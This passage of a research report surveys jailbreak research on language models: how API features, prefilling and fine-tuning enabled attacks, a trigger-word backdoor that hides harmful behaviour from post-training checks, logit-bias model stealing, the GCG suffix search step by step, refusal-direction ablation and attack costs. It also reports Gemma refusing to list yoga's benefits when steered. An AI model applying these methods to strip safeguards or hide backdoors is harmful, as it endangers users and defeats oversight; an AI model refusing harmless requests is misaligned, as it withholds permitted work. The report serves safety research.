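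The study by Andriushchenko and colleagues is fairly good evidence that access shaped the methods researchers used. They observe that an API's design can make new attacks possible but can also hamper attacks, and they adapted their technique to what each company's API offered. The study is weaker evidence that access shaped the choice of targets, because they attacked Claude even though its API did not provide log-probabilities.

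Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reject requests that use it, according to the *Model Migration Guide*, apparently a copy of Anthropic's documentation for developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates Opus 4.6 to February 2026, nearly two years after the EPFL team first published their attack. The restriction also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 also returns an error, and Anthropic advises customers to put their instructions in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation.

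Jailbreaks are a plausible reason for the withdrawal. Another is that newer Claude models reason before they answer, which fits badly with an answer the customer has already begun. The attack still works in principle on any open-weight model, because the person running it controls the whole text.

### Fine-tuning: retraining the model through the API

In 2023 customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning API uploaded example conversations and could set only one thing about the training itself, the number of passes over the data. If θ stands for the original weights and each of m examples has a system prompt s, a user message u and a desired reply a, training looks for the change Δθ that solves

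$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the desired replies more probable. No term in the training objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how fine-tuning changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 as judge. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the answers received the highest harmfulness score. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, 88.8% did, though none of the test instructions had appeared in the training data. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

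OpenAI screened data uploaded for fine-tuning, but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' largest set. GPT-4 gave all 100 its highest harmfulness score, so a better filter could have caught them. The team then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt a new, wholly obedient identity. Every filter they tried, including GPT-4, passed these examples, and training on them raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

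Customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. A company can't prevent this just by screening training data for harmful content.

Qi and colleagues also tested two remedies. Mixing 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original rate. The second remedy was to test each model after training. The team evaded it by adding three trigger words to each harmful training example and mixing in 100 refusals of requests without the triggers. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests that included the trigger words but only 4.2% of plain requests, so a routine check would have found little wrong.

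In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues extended the attack to GPT-4, which ordinary customers could not yet fine-tune. The team worked on the model as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI. They wrote or collected prompts that broke OpenAI's rules and got answers from an uncensored version of Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model. After fine-tuning on 340 of these pairs, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test prompts, up from 6.8%. It lost little of its ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, falling from 0.820 to 0.813.

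The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, which inflates the result. On 16 new and more difficult prompts, the retrained model answered ten immediately and the other six after a few turns of conversation. As with PAIR, the attackers used a model with downloadable weights to get something the closed model would not provide, in this case harmful text to train on.

After Zhan and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts out of training data, but the team's own examples still passed the filter. A few weeks later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that OpenAI's filter now blocked openly harmful training sets for GPT-4. Harmless sets still got through, and training on them raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

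OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service to all customers. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting to do so. In July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention attacks, and the company may simply have wanted to drop the product. Whatever the reason, an academic group that wins OpenAI credits for the first time today can't repeat either experiment on an OpenAI model.

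### How one study changed the access of the next

The clearest case of research changing later researchers' access began with a different kind of attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested how much of a closed model's weights they could recover through its API.

Their method relies on the shape of a model's last layer. For a prompt p, the earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

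$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

A model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, while its hidden dimension, h, is usually a few thousand. Every list of token scores therefore depends on only h underlying numbers. If an outsider collects more than h lists from different prompts, the extra ones are combinations of those already collected, so counting the independent lists reveals h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model that the team used as a check, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the correct answer. The same calculation also recovers the final-layer weight matrix, W, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

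No company returned complete lists of scores, so the team reconstructed them from two features. The API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias", a number that makes a chosen token more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four unlikely tokens at a time, which pushed them into the visible five alongside the token R that had ranked first. Each log-probability y then gave a score relative to R:

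$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

For example, if the token's log-probability is 8 above R's with a bias of 20, its real score is 12 below R's. Repeating this across the vocabulary produced a complete list of scores.

Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

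Carlini and colleagues attacked only five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they had advance approval to test. One team member worked at OpenAI. Before publishing, they told every affected company they knew of about the attack. They also deleted the extracted weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The change also disabled jailbreaks unrelated to stealing weights. Two teams had built searches similar to EPFL's, but theirs used logit bias to reveal the probability of a compliant reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that both attacks became ineffective once OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. The EPFL search still worked because it reads log-probabilities without using a bias. Jonathan Hayase, who led one of the two affected teams, also worked on the model-stealing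 paper.

The restriction had a reasonable aim, though the threat was modest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical danger in the loss of one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to others. The change also did not fully hide the scores, because they had shown that logit bias alone can reveal them with about 15 times as many queries. Outside researchers lost some useful tools as a result of the restriction. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, had proposed using full outputs to detect when a company changes its model, which would help researchers repeat a jailbreak experiment months later.

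Log-probabilities can leak information even without a logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how much a program could infer from only the 20 highest scores. The program often did better than chance at predicting details that the prompt had not asked about, sometimes after training on as few as 100 examples. This gives companies that still return 20 values a reason to restrict them further.

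### What the APIs expose in late 2026

Anthropic's API now gives attackers fewer controls than it did in 2024. Besides rejecting prefilled replies, Anthropic tells customers of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the settings that control the randomness of replies, and some values produce an error, so the 2023 attack that changed only those settings would have little to vary. Customers also can't turn off the reasoning the model does before answering or force it to call a particular tool.

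That reasoning may be the most useful new signal for an attacker. Like a log-probability, it could show that a refused request nearly succeeded. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but customers can request a readable summary. Reasoning probably also weakens the EPFL search, which works on the first word of the reply, because the model now writes a long hidden passage between the prompt and that word.

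Customers receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic was worried about distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's outputs, often through thousands of fake accounts. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and for all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if the customer has changed anything before the encrypted reasoning. Customers can discard the reasoning and continue without it.

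As in the logit-bias episode, a measure against copying also restricts safety researchers. Attackers can now use a jailbreak that rewrites earlier turns of a conversation on these models only if they give up the reasoning attached to those turns. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make the common ones.

Even text-only results go out of date when a provider retires the model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 on 11 December 2026, and two versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, but according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, researchers can request continued access through the External Researcher Access Program. That access may be more useful than the program's credits to researchers checking old jailbreak results.

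## Why white-box attack research runs on open-weight models

Attacks that use a model's gradients or activations need its weights, so academics have developed them on open-weight models. Many researchers whose attacks need only text also test them on open-weight models, although an API account would be enough. A company can change or retire a closed model at any time, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

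### How the models became available

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, so anyone could get them without applying. LLaMA was a base model with no safety training to make it refuse requests, so there was little to jailbreak.

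A group based mainly at American universities released Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, on 30 March. Vicuna refused some harmful requests, probably because ChatGPT had refused similar ones in those conversations. To comply with Meta's licence, the group at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA.

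Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, with chat versions that Meta had put through several rounds of manual red teaming, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues note in *HarmBench* (2024). It was a much harder target than Vicuna. Meta now allowed commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. The choice of models then widened quickly:

| Model family | Release | Parameters (billions) | Licence | Sizes that fit on one 80 GB card |
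|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Research only, by approval | 7, 13, 33 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Meta's own, with limits on commercial use | 7, 13 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | September and December 2023 | 7, 47 | Apache 2.0 | 7 |
| Gemma (Google) | February 2024 | 2, 7 | Google's own | both |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 8, 70 | Meta's own | 8 |
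| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 671 | MIT | none |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 | Apache 2.0 | up to 32 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 21, 117 | Apache 2.0 | both |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including publishing a modified copy of the model.

The last column assumes 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so a model needs about 2 GB of graphics memory per billion parameters just to hold its weights. A 7-billion-parameter (7B) model takes 14 GB, which fits on a good gaming card, while a 70B model takes 140 GB and needs at least two of the 80 GB cards that universities and cloud companies use. OpenAI's models are an exception because the company publishes them with most weights already compressed to about four bits. Researchers can compress other models in the same way, but this may change how a model behaves.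 Attacks that compute gradients or test many prompts at once need more memory.

Memory limits help explain why so much of this research uses models of 7 to 9 billion parameters or smaller. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) chose "lightweight" models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which let them run every experiment on a single card with 5 to 10 GB of memory.

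### GCG, step by step

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) nine days after Meta released Llama 2. Earlier automatic searches had mostly struggled against safety-trained models.

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which need not make sense. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that starts this way will usually go on to answer. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix optimized only to produce the word "Sure" might change the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

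Let x₁:ₙ be the tokens of the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let x* be the H tokens of the desired opening. The search minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the desired opening word for word. Only the suffix tokens may change. The search works as follows:

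1. The software starts with a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and computes the loss.
2. It represents each suffix token as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all others are 0. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each list. A strongly negative number for some token suggests that putting it in that position would lower the loss.
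3. For each of the 20 positions, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. This gives 5,120 possible swaps, from which it picks 512 at random.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts, measures the real loss for each and keeps the best.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new suffix and repeats the process 500 times.

Step 4 is necessary because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change, so the prediction is rough. But using the gradient cuts the number of runs per round to 512. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying every single-token swap would take 640,000.

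Step 2 requires the weights because the software computes the gradient by working backwards through every layer of the network, and no company's text API returns it. The loss in steps 1 and 4 is also hard to get from an API, because it depends on the probability of an exact reply that the model would almost never give, and the APIs that return log-probabilities list only the most likely tokens. A company could in principle return the loss for any text a customer chose, but GCG would need it 256,000 times for one suffix. Step 5 requires a model that gives the same answer each time, but the log-probabilities that Andriushchenko and colleagues got from GPT-4 Turbo varied between identical queries. Their random search is roughly GCG without the gradient, and it targets only the first word of the reply.

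Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier searches on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B. When they built a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 99% for Vicuna and 56% for Llama 2. The best earlier method, AutoPrompt, succeeded on 95% and 45%. AutoPrompt also uses gradients, but it chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there, whereas GCG considers all positions in each round. This small change mattered more on the harder task of making Llama 2 output an exact harmful sentence, where GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%.

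Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They summed the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 new requests, the resulting suffix worked 84% of the time on Llama 2 and 98% on Vicuna.

Zou and colleagues extended this to several models at once, again by adding up the gradients. The sum makes sense only if the models divide text into the same tokens, so that each entry refers to the same token in every model. Vicuna and Guanaco, another chat model, both inherited LLaMA's vocabulary, so the researchers could optimise one suffix on both. LLaMA's many descendants were therefore convenient for this research as well as easy to download. Some of the suffixes also worked on closed models.

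### Finding refusal inside the model

GCG uses the weights to search for a prompt, but researchers can also use them to find out where a refusal comes from. For each token it reads, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer adds to their values. Researchers call this list the residual stream and treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

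In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the models' activations that controls refusal. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at every layer and at several tokens just before the reply, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

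If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length one, and x is an activation, the model can't represent the direction after this change:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far the activation points towards refusal, and the formula subtracts that amount. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token, and the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The two experiments are better evidence together than either is alone, because they show that adding the direction can cause refusals and removing it can prevent them.

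Arditi and colleagues could also make the change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model writes in that direction. Unlike the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the edit needs no gradients or examples of harmful answers. The edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of 159 HarmBench requests. GCG, which builds a new suffix for each request, did about equally well on the two Qwen models where both methods had been tested.

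The edited Llama 2 models looked much safer under HarmBench's rules, which required Arditi and colleagues to keep each model's default system prompt. Success rates were 23% for the 7B model, 7% for the 13B model and 4% for the 70B model. Llama 2's default prompt contains safety instructions, and without it the rates rose to 80%, 61% and 63%. Qwen's rates barely changed. An attacker who has the weights can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figures are more relevant to open models.

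Later researchers have used the method widely but dispute that there is only one direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusal from one for harmfulness, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. But steering the model along any of these directions had much the same effect, so a single direction still seems a reasonable first approximation.

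Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, argue that the original comparison mixes up refusal with subject matter, because harmful and harmless instructions cover different topics. They compared each harmful request with a jailbroken version of the same request, and used a second network to break the activations into more specific features. Editing the weights on this basis gave an average success rate of 99% on four open models, against 38% for their run of Arditi and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that the attack is limited in how far it can be used directly on closed models, because it needs access to weights and activations.

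Knowledge of the internals can also make a prompt search faster. Winninger and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with over 95% accuracy as early as the third layer. They then used a GCG-style search to find suffixes that moved a harmful request to the harmless side. They report success rates of 80% to 95% within minutes or even seconds on recent small models, where GCG often failed or took hours.

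### Changing how the model picks its words

Whoever runs a model also controls how it turns probabilities into text. The software usually divides each token's raw score z by a number T, called the temperature, before computing probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only two possible opening words, with a score of 10 for the start of a refusal and 5 for "Sure". With the same prompt and weights, it outputs "Sure" about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 7.6% of the time at a temperature of 2.

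In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tried 49 sampling settings, with eight replies at each, and kept the most harmful of the 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues traced the paper's 89% success rate to this selection. It is difficult to separate the effect of the unusual settings from that of the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers to half of their plain requests from Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Repeated tries at an ordinary setting were therefore enough for many requests.

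This attack doesn't strictly need the weights, since many APIs have let customers set the temperature. But a company can remove that setting, as Anthropic largely has for Claude Fable 5.2, or limit how often customers can query the model. A researcher with a downloaded model faces neither restriction.

### Why text-only attacks run on open models too

Researchers run GCG and study refusal directions on open-weight models because they need access to gradients and activations. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are unsuitable for research on internal mechanisms. But the need for internal access can't explain why researchers also run text-only attacks on open models.

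Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, used open models even to represent closed ones. Their method trains a language model to invent attack strategies by rewarding it when the target gives a harmful answer. A well-defended target almost always refuses, so the attacker gets hardly any rewards to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the target on harmful data to weaken its defenses. A strategy earned one point if only the weakened copy gave a harmful answer and two if the real target did too. They could then tell how close a failed attempt had come, much as Andriushchenko and colleagues could from log-probabilities.

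They tested this version on 16 open models. For targets that an attacker couldn't fine-tune, they instead weakened the copy by putting examples in its prompt, which needs only text. They tested that version on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B "to simulate such black-box settings". Success rates were about 15% and 14%, compared with 5% on each model for ordinary reinforcement learning. A commercial API could have provided everything these two tests needed. An open model can stand in for a closed one when testing whether a method works without access to weights, but it lacks the filters that a company may put around its own model.

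#### A target that stays the same

Reproducibility is the best-documented reason for choosing open models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and both versions of GPT-3.5 have since become unavailable, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Researchers who keep a copy of an open model's weights can run the same version years later, though the results may differ slightly because hardware, software and compression also affect output.

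The same concern influenced the main jailbreak benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues left the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models out of HarmBench because the company had not guaranteed to keep them available past June 2024. They also trained their own judge from Llama 2 13B instead of using GPT-4, noting that closed models can change without warning. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges' labels with those of human experts on 300 prompts and responses. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The researchers chose Llama 3 because GPT-4 was "expensive to query and subject to change".

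Researchers can also test an open model without the product built around it. Mazeika and colleagues report that they could not directly measure how well the Claude and Gemini models resisted attacks, because the APIs included filters they couldn't remove. Michaelov and colleagues make the same point about hidden system prompts and other components.

#### Money and accounts

Text-only attacks often send a target many prompts, and an API charges for each one. Liu and colleagues' method samples up to 9,000 strategies per target, and GCG runs its target model far more often than that. Several attacks in HarmBench originally used closed models to write or judge prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced those models with Mixtral to save money, accepting that this might make the attacks less effective. The replacement also let them compare how much computing each method used.

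Researchers who download a model avoid per-query charges but still have to pay to run it. Those without a suitable machine can rent access to an open model from a cloud company, which charges by usage like any other API. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues designed JailbreakBench so that people could use it entirely this way. Renting text access still lets researchers test a model whose weights are fixed and public, but they need control of the machine to compute gradients.

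Users of downloaded models also have no account to lose for sending prohibited requests. This must make open models attractive to cautious researchers, but there is little evidence that it determines which models they attack. The fear of reprisals that Longpre and colleagues described led to milder attacks, which doesn't show that researchers switched models.

#### Comparison with earlier papers

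New researchers also copy the targets of older papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different ways of testing attacks in the earlier literature, and the comparisons between attacks rarely overlapped. Their benchmark, HarmBench, provided a shared set of harmful behaviours and a list of 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. The open models included Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen, Baichuan 2, Koala, Orca 2 and Mistral. Nine of the 20 existing open text-only models were versions of Llama 2 or were fine-tuned from a Llama model.

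JailbreakBench covered only four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Contributors could submit attacks on any model, but Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues suggested always including Vicuna and Llama 2 to make results directly comparable. The two models are very different targets. A well-known handwritten prompt succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2, while PAIR succeeded on 69% and none. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on about 90% for both.

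Sharing a target doesn't guarantee comparable results. Researchers have reported very different success rates for GCG on Llama 2-7B:

| Test by | Requests | Judge | GCG's success rate on Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench, their own collection | Refusal phrases | 56% |
| Arditi and colleagues | 159 from HarmBench | HarmBench's trained judge | 34.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3-30B with written instructions | 18% |
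| Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B with written instructions | 3% |

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search for only 250 rounds, half the usual number. A fixed model removes one source of variation, but researchers trying to beat an old result must still use the same requests, judge and settings.

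Researchers still use the 2023 models in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues' October study covers Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B as well as Qwen3-8B, which was itself 18 months old. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B alongside Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2023 or 2024. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests seven open models but concentrates on Llama 2-13B. That model gave harmful answers to 14% of plain requests, which left room to see the effect of an experiment, while several of the others already exceeded 80%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses newer models, extracting refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B.

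### Whether this is good practice

Open models have allowed researchers to study why jailbreaks work as well as how often they succeed. Arditi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes interfere with the refusal direction as it passes through the model. Winninger and colleagues found that one part of a model normally attended to the harmful word in a request, but attended to the suffix instead when a successful one was present. Researchers couldn't have learned either of these from a closed model's replies.

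Work on defences needs weights too. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly attacked a Mistral 7B model with GCG during training and taught it to refuse the resulting prompts. GCG's success rate against the trained model was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2-7B. The defence was less effective against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which suggests that training against one attack doesn't protect a model against every attack. A university group could develop and test this method only because it could train the model itself.

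Open models also matter in their own right because people and companies run them in their products, so a weakness in one can affect users directly. A malicious user can download a model and remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall or repair copies already in circulation. Arditi and colleagues hoped their results would inform the debate on releasing weights responsibly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*, say that white-box attacks "could be unrealistic" because running the models takes powerful hardware and most people use commercial ones. They nevertheless tested their own text-only attack on JailbreakBench's four models, including the open-weight Vicuna and Llama 2. Their objection is strongest for attacks intended for closed models, and applies little to research on mechanisms or on what someone could do with a downloaded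 model.

An attacker who has a model's weights can permanently remove its refusals by editing or fine-tuning it, and so has little reason to spend hours on a prompt search such as GCG to find a separate suffix for each request. GCG's practical importance for misuse therefore depends largely on whether its suffixes work on models the attacker can't download. Its scientific value depends less on this, because a gradient search can reveal weaknesses that safety training has left in a model.

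The narrow range of targets is harder to defend. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates were similar for small and large models within a family but varied widely between families. Researchers with one graphics card can therefore learn something about a 70B model by studying its 7B relative, but they may learn little from Llama 2 and Vicuna about models that other companies trained differently. Testing small models from several families would address part of this problem at modest cost.

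## What attacks cost and who supplied the computing

Attacks on open-weight models take time on a graphics card, while attacks on closed models incur API charges. Both are fairly easy to estimate. If a $1,000 grant pays for a typical study of closed models, cost alone probably didn't keep academics from studying them.

### Attacks on closed models

For N harmful requests, a study of several closed models costs

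$$C = \sum_{m} N K_m \left(T_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in},m} + T_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out},m}\right) + C_{\text{attacker}} + C_{\text{judge}}$$

where K is the average number of attempts per request on model m, T the number of tokens the researcher sends or receives in each attempt, and p the price per token. The last two terms cover the model that writes the prompts, in methods such as PAIR, and the model that scores the replies.

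GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Google Cloud has charged $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon since 1 December 2026. Sending a million tokens to each of the three models costs $20 in total, and receiving a million from each costs $100 in total.

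The number of tokens depends on the attack. For their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B and counted the tokens used by the target and by any helper model. They did not separate input from output, so the table below gives a low figure, with every token at the input price, and a high one, with every token at the output price. Both figures cover 100 requests on each of the three closed models.

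| Attack | Tokens per request | Low cost | High cost | Success rate on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker (presents the request as code to complete) | 889 | $2 | $9 | 57.5% |
| Flip (reverses parts of the text) | 2,406 | $5 | $24 | 19.5% |
| ReNeLLM (hides the request inside a harmless task) | 5,682 | $11 | $57 | 66% |
| Best-of-N (makes many small random edits) | 28,781 | $58 | $288 | 11% |
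| PAIR (one model rewrites prompts for another) | 74,162 | $148 | $742 | 37% |
| ActorBreaker (spreads the request over a conversation) | 81,789 | $164 | $818 | 68% |
| LLM-Adaptive (the EPFL team's template and search) | 444,005 | $888 | $4,440 | 97% |

By this estimate, $1,000 pays for PAIR on all three models, and for the cheapest attacks many times over. The EPFL search could cost more than the grant. Its three-model figure is hypothetical because Anthropic's API doesn't return the log-probabilities the search needs. Xu and colleagues call the search gradient-based, although it uses no gradients.

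OpenAI's credits work only on OpenAI's models, so a grant holder would need other funding for Claude and Gemini. PAIR's share of the cost on GPT-6.2 Astra alone is $59 to $297.

These figures are probably too low for current models, because the newest closed models reason before answering and Llama 3 8B does not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all charge for reasoning at the output price. PAIR sends up to 90 prompts per request, so if a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, 100 requests could produce 18 million reasoning tokens. Those tokens would cost $720 on GPT-6.2 Astra and a total of $1,800 across the three models. A PAIR study of one OpenAI model could then use up nearly the whole grant.

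PAIR stops as soon as it succeeds, so more resistant models cost more to attack. But the estimate uses the closed model's price for the attacker model's tokens, and most researchers would run an open-weight attacker for much less.

#### Scoring the replies

A judge that scores only the final replies adds little to the cost. In PAIR, however, the judge scores every attempt, which could mean 9,000 calls per target. At about 1,000 tokens per call, three targets would take 27 million tokens, which would cost $216 with GPT-6.2 Astra as the judge. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest text model on OpenAI's price list, would cost under $2 at the discounted Flex rate, not counting the tokens in its short verdicts.

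Cheaper judges make more mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 300 questions. The most accurate had three AI agents vote on the verdict, and its estimate of the attack success rate differed from the human one by 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points, but it ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the tokens. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge and Llama Guard as a check. When the two disagreed, computer science undergraduates decided, so the study's token costs don't include this human labour.

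#### Discounts and free access

Google halves its prices for requests that customers submit in batches and collect later, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates. An attack such as CodeAttacker suits batching well because the researcher can write all the prompts in advance. PAIR could run as three batches, one for each round, if the researcher doesn't mind waiting. Batching doesn't work for the EPFL search because each change depends on the result of the previous one and there may be thousands of rounds.

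The search could also cost less because it sends nearly the same prompt each time. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the usual price, for input that its servers have recently processed and stored. This discount applies only to the unchanged text at the start of a prompt, and providers usually require that text to be fairly long, so it might save little or nothing with the EPFL template.

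Some of Google's Flash models, its faster and cheaper line, are free to use within limits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has no free tier. Google uses free users' content to improve its products, so a researcher who develops a new attack on the free tier gives it to Google before publishing it.

Researchers budgeting for tests of Claude Fable 5.2 have to allow for other models answering some of their queries. Anthropic sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable Claude models when its safeguards flag them, and API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. Jailbreak test sets contain many such queries, so a researcher who doesn't record which model answered could pay to test Fable 5.2 and get results for Claude Opus.

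### Gradient searches on open models

GCG, the search for a suffix that makes a model comply, costs computing time. The number of graphics-card hours is roughly

$$H = \frac{N \times S \times B \times t}{3600}$$

where N is the number of requests, S the number of steps, B the number of candidate suffixes tested at each step and t the time in seconds for the model to process one candidate. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps and 512 candidates, or 256,000 candidates per request.

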